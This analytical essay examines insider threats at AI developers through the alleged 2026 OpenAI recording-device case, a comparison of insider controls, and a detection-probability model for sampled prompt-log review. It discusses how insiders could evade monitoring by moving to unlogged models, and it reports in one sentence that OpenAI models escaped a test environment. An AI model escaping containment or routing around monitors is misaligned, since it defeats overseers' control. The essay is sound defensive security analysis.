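OpenAI and Anthropic hold their employees' private ChatGPT and Claude accounts, respectively, on their own servers, so neither needs a subpoena or a password to access them. The Stored Communications Act exempts access that the service's provider authorises. California's rule covers what an employer asks of its employee, so on its face it doesn't prevent a company from searching data it already holds.

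The companies' own terms matter more here. OpenAI's four reasons for opening a consumer's chats include investigating a security incident and handling legal matters, and a suspected theft of model weights could fall under either. According to the ConductAtlas comparison, Anthropic's privacy policy lets it use personal data to investigate unauthorised access to its own systems and networks, which describes an insider case almost exactly. Both companies' terms apply to customers in general, and these clauses don't exempt the company's own staff.

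Routine checks would be much harder to fit under the same terms. A manager who wanted to know whether an engineer was applying for other jobs would have none of OpenAI's four reasons, and the access log would record the attempt. The terms are less clear about automated screening. OpenAI says it may monitor any content on its services to prevent misuse and protect its systems, and it already does this for every user. Giving employees' accounts extra screening would be a different practice, which a customer reading the policy would not expect.

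European staff have more protection. OpenAI tells its European users that they can object to processing based on its legitimate interests, and data protection law restricts reusing personal data for an incompatible purpose. An employer would have to explain why data it collected to answer a customer's questions should become evidence in a disciplinary case. It could probably justify this for a serious theft, but not for a minor breach of policy.

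OpenAI's division into separate companies doesn't provide much of a barrier either. Its 2023 staff notice makes OpenAI OpCo and OpenAI Ireland jointly responsible for employees' data, alongside whichever company employs them. The same two companies provide ChatGPT to the public. If OpenAI wants to separate its roles as employer and provider, it has to rely on internal rules about who may access which data.

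Microsoft faced a similar problem in 2012, when it searched a blogger's private Hotmail account to find out who had leaked its unreleased software. The search led to an employee. Microsoft's terms permitted the search, but customers and privacy groups objected after court documents made it public in 2014. The company then said it would refer suspected thefts of its property to law enforcement instead of inspecting customers' private content itself.

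AI developers could adopt the same rule, which would protect customers but slow down investigations. A developer that keeps the right to search accounts should at least tell its staff that it does, and require someone outside the employee's management chain to approve each search.

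## The OpenAI recording-device case

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in a conference room used by the company's executives. They allege that he asked an internal OpenAI tool about the company's meeting rooms and later got help with the device through a chatbot account linked to his wife. OpenAI runs the internal tool, but an employer normally can't see an account like the second one. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and no jury has heard the evidence.

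### From the first questions to the arrest

The engineer joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the FBI's allegations, based on an agent's affidavit (a sworn statement) filed with the court.

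The engineer allegedly began in about mid-August by asking a "productivity agent", an AI assistant for OpenAI's staff, which meeting rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings, and where staff usually met external partners. Prosecutors say he also asked about building addresses and calendars, according to Bot Mutiny's news report *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026).

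The device was found in a room that OpenAI's leaders used for internal meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners. Only executives and their assistants could reserve the room, and the engineer was not authorized to enter it. Cameras elsewhere in the office showed him near the room on ten days in September.

Between 24 and 30 September, someone used the wife's chatbot account to ask for help with a recording device. Prosecutors say the engineer was the one using the account, and that he hid the device behind a television in the conference room around 28 September. Staff found it two days later.

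OpenAI then worked with the FBI. By 5 October a camera was in the room, and prosecutors say it filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The same day, he left a bag in a printer room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar device, which they removed. He collected the bag the next day and told the company several things had been stolen. The list Gioino quotes includes a credit card and about $500 in cash, but no recording device.

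The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and the court unsealed the complaint four days later. He faces one count under the Wiretap Act, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the charge as "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept speech. Under that wording, prosecutors don't have to prove that the device recorded anyone. This could matter at trial because OpenAI could not recover any files from the device its staff found.

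### Two sets of AI records

The prompts to the productivity agent and the prompts to the chatbot come from separate systems, and different evidence links each set to the engineer.

| | Internal productivity agent | Chatbot account linked to the wife |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use | Finding out about rooms, buildings and calendars | Getting help with a recording device |
| When | From about mid-August | 24 to 30 September |
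| Who held the record | OpenAI, as the employer | The chatbot's provider, which press reports do not identify |
| When investigators had it | By 13 October at the latest | By 13 October at the latest |
| Published link to the engineer | None beyond his use of a staff tool | Shared identifiers and IP addresses, and a reference to his own chatbot account |

The affidavit quotes what the engineer allegedly typed into the productivity agent about two months earlier. These quotes are rare public evidence that OpenAI keeps the text of what staff ask at least one internal tool and can match it to a person, presumably through a work login. OpenAI has not explained when anyone there first read those prompts. It is also unclear which model the agent used, and therefore whether OpenAI's promise to monitor all internal work with its Astra-class models would have applied.

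How OpenAI could obtain the chatbot conversations depends on which company provided the account. In mid-October it was still unknown whether the account was for OpenAI's own ChatGPT, according to Gioino. If it was with another company, OpenAI would probably have depended on the FBI to obtain the conversations. If it was for ChatGPT, OpenAI held both sets of records and was at once the alleged victim, the suspect's employer and his wife's chatbot provider. It would then have faced the question Microsoft faced when it searched a blogger's Hotmail account, although an FBI request would have settled much of it.

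Investigators did not treat the name on the account as decisive. They noted that the account shared unique identifiers and IP addresses with the engineer's personal chatbot account and contained a reference to it. The IP addresses are the weakest of these links, since people on the same home connection usually share one. The identifiers may be better evidence if they show that both accounts were used on the same phone or computer, but couples share those too. None of this proves which of two people typed a particular prompt.

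The engineer's wife would be an obvious witness on who used the chatbot. The complaint does not charge her, and prosecutors say she left for Saudi Arabia in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. But if the footage and the contents of the bag are as prosecutors describe them, they connect the engineer to the device regardless of who used the chatbot.

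The speed of the investigation probably also helped. The FBI had the chatbot prompts within 13 days of the last one, when even deleted conversations might still have been on the provider's servers. If the device had stayed hidden until the new year, investigators might have recovered much less.

### What led to the discovery

The published accounts all begin with staff finding the device in the room, including the Justice Department's account and OpenAI's own statement, which Gold (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding a ‘sophisticated recording device’*. Neither OpenAI nor the Justice Department explained why anyone had looked behind the television.

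Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had been alerted to the engineer's prompts before the discovery. OpenAI had not replied when Gioino's article came out on 14 October, and reports on the November hearings don't mention an answer.

It seems unlikely that an AI log alerted OpenAI early. If OpenAI had become suspicious in August, it would probably have watched its executives' meeting rooms more closely, but this room had no camera when the device was installed. OpenAI also asked its own AI models to help work out what its staff had found, according to *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (Bonifacic, 2026). Anyone who had already read the chatbot prompts would have had a good idea of what it was. An alert in the last days of September remains possible, and OpenAI may have reasons not to disclose its detection methods.

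It isn't clear that the prompts should have raised an alarm, since most of the questions about meeting rooms looked like ordinary work. The engineer was also allegedly interested in where important meetings took place, which was unusual for someone with no role in arranging them, but a reviewer would have needed to know the engineer's job and permissions to notice this. The chatbot's provider had the more revealing prompts, but its reviewers could easily have taken them for a hobby project if they didn't know about the conference room.

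The two sets of prompts look much worse together than separately. The FBI could compare them because it already had a device, a room and a suspect. If the provider was an outside company, nobody could have compared them in September.

### The defence and the state of the case

In October the engineer's lawyers asked the public to withhold judgment. Officials were describing the arrest in sweeping terms at the time. FBI director Kash Patel linked it to one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, and the US attorney in San Francisco called protecting American innovation a matter of national security.

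At a hearing on 19 October, prosecutors also alleged that the engineer, a Saudi national, had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was recruiting him for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. They said the Saudi consulate had offered to help fund his release, and argued that he might flee. His lawyers disputed this, but magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered him to stay in custody, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026).

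After the engineer pleaded not guilty, his lawyers asked for a speedy trial. On 17 November, district judge Vince Chhabria set the trial for 20 January 2027. According to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, the judge was worried that the defence was not getting all the evidence it should. Prosecutors are contesting the defence's plan to review the evidence with Anthropic's Claude.

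A week later, Tse agreed to release the engineer on a $1 million bond over the prosecutors' objection, according to CNBC and Fox Business's *Saudi national accused of bugging OpenAI executive conference room to be freed* (Compton, 2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reported that the engineer was to pay $500,000 and three long-term friends were to guarantee the rest. He was due to leave jail the next day with an ankle monitor.

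Reports differ on why the judge granted bail. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* attributes the decision to insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site relaying CNBC, reports that the judge saw no imminent flight risk. The reasons are compatible, since a man with no proven link to a foreign government has less help in fleeing. The judge ruled only on whether he could await trial at home, not on whether he is guilty.

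The defence made its strongest public argument so far in its motion for release, which said prosecutors had admitted they had "found no new evidence" for the theory that the defendant was stealing trade secrets, or for speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to treat the investigation as complete.

Prosecutors also say they found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's personal computer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release* (2026), these include dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many involving "what may be trade secrets". This doesn't necessarily contradict the defence. Prosecutors may have had the recordings before the period that "new" refers to, and possessing a recording of a confidential discussion is different from passing it to a competitor or a government.

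The defence's argument weakens the claim of spying more than it weakens the charge. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage, and they can try to prove illegal recording without showing that he meant to give the recordings to anyone. On the question of theft, OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that the engineer stole customer data or source code. At the end of November, the trial was still due to start with jury selection on 20 January.

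### Whether the AI help made a difference

Even if prosecutors prove everything they allege, it will be hard to tell how much the AI tools helped. An employee can learn a lot about meeting rooms from a shared calendar, a colleague or a walk around the building. The engineer's alleged presence near the room on ten days in September suggests that he could have learned at least as much by watching who went in. The productivity agent might have saved him time, but the published evidence doesn't show that he needed it.

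The dates raise a similar doubt about the chatbot. Its alleged involvement began on 24 September, but prosecutors say the recordings on the engineer's computer came from throughout the month. If that is right, some probably predate the chatbot prompts, and most predate the device's installation on about 28 September. Press reports do not make clear how he allegedly made the earlier ones. They may have come from other equipment or from meetings he was entitled to attend.

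An engineer could also have found help with a recording device on ordinary websites. To show that he needed AI, prosecutors would have to find evidence that he had tried without it and failed, or that the chatbot solved a problem he could not have solved himself. They have no legal reason to look for it, because the charge is the same either way.

An employer that can't see an employee's personal account early in an investigation may still benefit if police later obtain the chats, as they apparently did within two weeks in this case. An employee who uses a relative's login cannot count on the relative's name to hide the connection. The same result would be unlikely if the employee used a model running on a private computer.

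One prosecution is also too little evidence to estimate how often insiders use AI in this way. This case became public because somebody found a recording device behind a television. An employee who copied documents or remembered their contents would leave no device to find, and the police would have no reason to ask an AI provider for that employee's chats.

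## Which insider controls reach which source

In the recording-device case, staff found the device in a room, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone had read a suspicious prompt before that. Similarly, most insider controls cover files, machines, network connections and doors. Only log review covers the advice an AI gives, and only for models whose logs the developer holds.

### What each control covers

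Access grants are the permissions that let a person open a system, including an internal model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a strict form, called two-party control, that the company uses for its model weights. An employee requesting access must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A developer could use the same procedure for a helpful-only model, and would then know who had asked for the model, why and for how long, even if nobody read the prompts. Access grants have no effect on a model that the developer doesn't run.

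Reviewing logs can catch a revealing question before the person who asked it does anything else. This only works if the company logs the tool, and a developer can be wrong about which of its tools are covered. The Next Web reported that Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its biological classifiers were off on its feedback platforms.

Software allowlisting can stop someone from running an open-weight model on a company laptop, but not on a private computer. Anthropic combines allowlisting with device authorisation, which lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain model weights. This keeps the most sensitive work on machines that the company can inspect.

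Outbound traffic controls limit what data may leave a company's network, where it may go and how fast. A speed limit protects model weights mainly because they are so large. If a company capped traffic out of a secure environment at ten megabits per second, a two-terabyte set of weights would take about 18 days to leave, giving the security team time to notice, while a one-megabyte document would take less than a second. Rules about destinations matter more for documents, since blocking a connection stops files of any size.

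Some companies also use data loss prevention tools. Such a tool compares text or files leaving a work device with patterns taken from the company's own material, and warns someone or blocks the transfer when it finds a match. It would react if an engineer pasted unreleased code into a rival's chatbot, but not if the engineer asked a general question. Anthropic's February 2026 list of ten notable security controls doesn't include such a tool, but the list is about protecting model weights, and the company may well have one.

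Investigation after the fact reaches the most sources. Once investigators have a suspect, they can read internal logs, examine company devices, and get a provider's records or a private computer through the police and the courts. But they can't begin until something else raises suspicion.

### The controls against the sources

The table shows what each control can do about an exchange with a model. "Prevents" means the control can stop the exchange, "detects" means it can alert someone, and "helps afterwards" means it can supply evidence to someone who is already suspicious. The table separates company laptops from private devices because the device an insider uses often matters more than the model.

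| Control | Internal models | Open-weight model on a company laptop | Open-weight model on a private machine | Personal account on a company laptop | Personal account on a private device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access grants | Prevents | None | None | None | None |
| Log review | Detects | None | None | None | None |
| Software allowlisting | None | Prevents | None | Prevents, for unapproved apps only | None |
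| Outbound traffic controls | None | None | None | Prevents, if the company blocks the provider | None |
| Tools that detect pasted company data | None | None | None | Detects, if the prompt contains company data | None |
| Later investigation | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards, if police can search the machine | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards, through legal process |

Later investigation is the only control that reaches a conversation on a private device. A personal account with the employer's own service is a partial exception, because the employer holds the chats, though its privacy terms limit what it may do with them.

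If an insider has to send company files to get a useful answer, outbound traffic controls and data detection tools can block or report the transfer, but they don't reveal what the person asked.

Access grants also limit the use of internal models less than the word "prevents" suggests. They can restrict a helpful-only model to a few specialists, but a developer wants nearly all its technical staff to use its best coding model, so log review is the main control left for that model.

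### An example of sampled review

Companies rarely have people read every logged prompt, so the chance of catching an insider depends on how much the company reviews and how well. A simple formula shows how these combine. Suppose an insider makes n revealing requests, meaning requests that would give a clue to the insider's intentions if understood, and makes a share s of them on the logged system. The company reviews each logged request with probability p, and a review recognises a revealing request with probability q.

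The chance that the company both reviews and recognises a particular logged request is pq, so the chance that it misses the request is 1 − pq. There are sn logged requests. If each one is independent of the others, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − pq)^(sn), and the chance of at least one detection is:

1 − (1 − pq)^(sn)

This example uses n = 40, p = 0.25 and q = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. They give the company a 12.5% chance of catching each logged request. The table shows the result for different values of s, and for a company that reviews everything (p = 1).

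| Share of requests on the logged system (s) | Revealing requests in the log | Chance of detection if the company reviews a quarter | Chance of detection if the company reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 41% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 23% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Reviewing a sample of logged requests works well against someone who asks everything on the company's own tools, since even a modest chance of catching each request adds up over 40 requests. Reviewing a larger share helps a lot when only a few of the requests are in the log, but it doesn't help when none are.

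The result also depends heavily on q, and 0.5 is a generous estimate for the questions insiders are most likely to ask, because those look like ordinary work. If reviewers recognised only one such request in a hundred, the chance of detection would be about 10% with all 40 requests logged and a quarter of them reviewed. Reviewing all of them would raise it only to 33%. A company would then gain more by giving reviewers context, such as the person's job and current projects, than by having them read more prompts.

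The formula's weakest assumption is that requests are independent. If an insider's first question looks like ordinary work, their later ones probably will too. Suppose review can recognise every request from half of insiders and none from the other half. The average q is still 0.5, but the chance of catching a given insider falls from 99.5% to about 50%, however many requests they make.

How a company samples matters for the same reason. If it picked a quarter of its staff and read everything they asked, it would have at most a 25% chance of catching a particular insider. Sampling some of everyone's requests is much better. Anthropic did this in February, when it ran its monitor on at least 10% of most employees' code edits and commands. This monitor had no chance of catching the small minority who had opted out.

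A detection in the formula is also only a flag, and someone still has to distinguish it from the false alarms. Suppose 3,000 employees make 200 requests a week each and the company reviews a quarter of them. If review wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, it produces about 150 false alarms a week. An insider who spread 40 revealing requests over four weeks would add about five true alarms to 600 false ones, and a tired reviewer could easily dismiss all five.

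### Whether stricter logging only moves misuse elsewhere

A common objection to logging is that a dishonest employee who knows about it will ask somewhere else. In the formula, stricter logging raises p but lowers s, so the company may record more of its honest staff's questions and none from the employee it was worried about.

With the numbers used above, the shift would have to be nearly complete to reduce detection much. If reviewing everything instead of a quarter led the insider to take nine-tenths of their questions elsewhere, the chance of detection would fall from 99.5% to 94%. For questions that review detects only 1% of the time, the same change would cut the chance from about 10% to 4%. The objection is therefore most convincing for ordinary-looking questions, which logging was unlikely to catch anyway.

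An insider who moves to outside tools is usually working with weaker ones, which matters for a long technical task but hardly at all for simple advice.

Losing access to company information is probably a bigger drawback of using an outside model. An internal assistant can search documents and code that no outside model has. The engineer in the recording-device case allegedly used OpenAI's staff tool to look for internal documentation about executives visiting Saudi Arabia. A court filing also alleges that he asked which officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. An outside chatbot could not have answered either request without OpenAI's documents.

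The alleged help with the device itself came from an outside account and needed no company information. One unproven case can't establish how insiders usually behave, but this one fits what the reply to the objection would predict, which is that questions about the company stay on the company's tools, where it can log them, while general questions can go anywhere.

An insider who takes company material to an outside model can be caught by controls on outbound traffic, so logging and data controls are more useful together than either would be alone.

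For the most dangerous subjects, displacement can be an improvement. Someone who leaves a helpful-only model for a public account faces refusals and classifiers, and the outside provider keeps a record. They could instead choose an open-weight model, which would be less restricted but also less capable.

Monitoring may also push honest staff to unmonitored AI tools. If people think a manager might read every prompt, some will take embarrassing or half-formed questions to a private account, perhaps with company details in them. A competitor would then hold information that the developer could have kept on its own servers. Developers have published no figures on how often this happens. They could reduce it by telling staff what reviewers look for and who can read the results.

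The objection is a good reason not to rely on logging alone, but it does little to justify less logging, especially for helpful-only models and tools that can search company documents, because those have no close substitute outside the lab.

### Controlling the act instead of the advice

A developer can avoid most of these difficulties by focusing on what an insider does. Stealing model weights requires permission to read them, a place to copy them and a way to get them out. An insider needs all three whether they consulted an internal model, a rival's chatbot or nobody. The developer also owns these systems, so it doesn't face the legal limits that apply to private accounts. It can refuse a request for access without guessing the person's intent.

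Reducing standing permissions, which people hold whether or not they need them that day, is probably the most useful step. If 500 engineers can each open 20 sensitive data stores all year but need only two in a given month, there are 10,000 combinations of person and store that could go wrong at any time. Temporary grants would cut this to about 1,000 and leave a record of the reason for each grant.

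In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to harden its defences, which took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing model weights or customer data. It had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, made internal services verify each other's identity before communicating, and retired some old infrastructure and shared services. It now monitors individual machines more closely, so it can see unexpected behaviour as it happens.

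For this effort, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, rotated some researchers out of model training, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic explained the effort mainly as a response to well-resourced attackers and to its own growing use of autonomous agents. The changes should also work against a dishonest employee, because the blocks on connections apply to everyone. However, the company didn't say how many accounts lost access or how many kept it, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

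Three of the ten security controls that Anthropic listed in February mainly stop someone with a stolen login: hardware security keys, hourly logins for privileged cloud accounts, and rules that reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. An employee using their own account in the office would satisfy all three. Two-party approval is more relevant to insiders because a colleague has to agree, although a busy colleague may approve a plausible request without much thought.

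Physical security also works regardless of the AI model involved. In 2025, Anthropic said it was preparing for physical attacks such as the planting of surveillance devices in offices and the coercion of employees. Its measures included layered office security, visitor control and secure destruction of storage media. In October 2026, it added the physical security of its data centres to a broader set of improvements due by July 2027, citing the growth of its own data centres.

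One serious limit of controlling what insiders do is that they can misuse access they legitimately hold. A researcher may be allowed to read thousands of files of training code but understand only a small part of them. With a capable model's help, the researcher could find the few files that contain the valuable ideas and understand those ideas. The company would have no reason to deny the researcher permission to read the files, and the researcher would not need to transfer anything large.

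The complexity of their own code has long given developers some accidental protection. OpenAI's main code repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some would-be attackers, according to AsiaOne, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. Better AI advice therefore lets a dishonest employee do more with the permissions they already have, which strengthens the case for narrow permissions. Developers also still need to review logs, because the internal model's log may be the only place where such a search looks unusual.

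### What Anthropic says it covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), its voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, contains the most precise published statement of which insiders a lab's security is meant to stop. The version that took effect on 14 May 2025 classed insiders as sophisticated if they had permanent access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, and as basic if they had neither. Under AI Safety Level 3, its enhanced standard of protection, Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders and those compromised by a state.

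"Sophisticated" is misleading here because the definition depends on access, not skill. An engineer who can request access to the weights would be a sophisticated insider even if careless, and someone in the finance department would be a basic insider even if they were a brilliant hacker. The scope therefore excludes the people who work most closely with the models. The definition could include a large share of the technical staff, since being able to request access is enough, but Anthropic gave no headcount. It is also unclear whether the definition includes people at the cloud companies whose machines hold the weights.

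Anthropic said later that month that it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. It had drawn the same distinction in its February 2026 report, where it acknowledged that stopping these insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made. That report predates the hardening work that began in April, so it may understate the current protection.

The standard is also limited to the theft of model weights, so it doesn't cover an employee who misuses a model by asking it questions or who takes research documents. Other parts of Anthropic's security programme cover documents and customer data, but the company hasn't given a comparable account of which insiders those parts should stop.

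Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendation goes much further on insiders. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should be able to argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" would get little help in causing a catastrophe. That argument has to cover internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products.

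Anthropic expects this would require an internal usage policy, backed by strict divisions between projects, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop staff from bypassing it. The controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive and the engineers with the most access.

This is the right target for internal models, because it covers both the most trusted people and the least restricted tools. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendations by itself. Its own plan at the same threshold is the "eyes on everything" goal, due on 1 January 2027, under which AI would search the company's records. Such a search can detect misuse but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly reach the threshold as soon as early 2027, close to the goal's due date.

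### Estimates against RAND's levels

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies near RAND's Security Level 3, which is supposed to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hacking organisations, and Level 5 should plausibly stop most of their top-priority operations.

This estimate is more generous about insiders than Anthropic's own description. It also comes from one author's reading of public information. The same essay cites several incidents at Anthropic in spring 2026, including the accidental exposure of Claude Code's source code, as evidence of weak basic security.

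A single level also hides large differences in strength between controls. According to the essay, Anthropic's software allowlisting already meets a Level 4 requirement. Anthropic's outbound traffic limits only partly meet one, because the company enforces them in the network and Level 4 requires enforcement in hardware. Less information is available about OpenAI. An insider needs only one weak control, and Anthropic similarly writes in its roadmap that "security is fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link".

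Level 3 is best read as a rough statement about outside criminals, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a trusted engineer decided to steal something.

### Reported lapses at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that staff had raised security concerns with the company's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. According to AsiaOne, their main complaint was that information was too widely available. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could read technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

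Reuters' sources said OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain its model weights or all of its code. It has restricted access to sensitive work, as one of Reuters' sources confirmed, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

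These accounts are compatible if the staff were describing earlier practice and OpenAI was describing its current practice. The sources are anonymous, and some may have left before the changes. But an outside test in September suggests that an ordinary employee's account could still give broad access. Researchers at the security startup Hacktron started with a bug in OpenAI's community forum and reached the company's main code repository through a compromised employee account in less than 72 hours. They submitted one harmless change and stopped without reading the source code, according to Plumb (2026), in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*.

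Hacktron's researchers were outsiders, but for the last part of the route they had only the access that the employee's tools already had. They wrote that they could in theory have reached Slack and email too, because staff can connect those services to ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool. So an employee's AI assistant can combine many separate permissions. Plumb reports that security teams need to distinguish what a coding agent can read from what it can change. The limits on reading matter more against a dishonest insider who wants secrets.

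In a separate set of warnings, two employees emailed top executives about OpenAI's models months before the models escaped a test environment in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report. The executives replied that testing had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI also initially dismissed security flaws that independent researchers had found. It now says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on such reports.

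These warnings are evidence about how the company weighed security against speed, though not direct evidence about insider controls. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, made the same criticism of AI leaders in general, writing that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was tightening isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems, and it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It was responding to a model's behaviour, but narrower permissions limit people too. A quarter of its product engineers took part in a security sprint, and in November it announced another, with help from an outside firm, Cathedral Systems. It also plans to more than quadruple its rewards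 for reports of critical flaws.

*Security on the path to AGI*, OpenAI's general account of its security programme, mentions advanced access controls, security monitoring and physical safeguards. Those are the right categories, and the reported lapses were mostly in how consistently the company applied them. Researchers interviewed for DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (2026) drew a similar lesson from the recording device and called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information.

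### What the controls cost staff

Tighter controls slow people down, and AI developers have relied on openness more than most companies with valuable secrets. Their comparatively open research practices help them recruit and encourage creative work, according to EconoTimes, citing the Reuters report. A researcher who can read a colleague's code may spot a mistake or reuse an idea, and restricting access to code by project would make both less likely.

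Anthropic built prototypes of isolated environments and ran real workloads in them to measure how much productivity it would lose. By May 2026, it was sceptical that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. In October it said it had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. It has not published the productivity figures, which would help other developers decide how much isolation is practical for them.

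Log review affects privacy more than the other controls. Staff who use an assistant all day will sometimes ask it about an illness, a pay dispute or a difficult manager, and a system that reads everything will capture those questions too. Controls on actions are less intrusive, since a record that someone opened a data store reveals little about their life. This is a good reason to use access controls wherever they would work equally well, and to reserve close reading of prompts for the models and tools that need it most.

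Complete logs could also discourage people from raising concerns. The 2025 version of Anthropic's policy promised staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches. An employee who drafted such a report with the company's model would leave a copy under their own name. If staff believed that managers used logs to identify critics, the company would lose warnings like the ones OpenAI received before its models escaped. A developer could reduce this risk by barring reviewers from searching for complaints and having someone outside management check that they comply.

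*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff what they would accept before introducing stricter controls, and offering security teams under pressure support such as counselling and flexible working. Its author argues that companies will not adopt a design that ignores the people who work under it. Staff will probably still dislike having their prompts read, even if they are consulted first. Applying the same rules to executives, as Anthropic recommends for the industry, would give staff a better reason to accept those rules, and it would cover the people who could do the most damage with their access.
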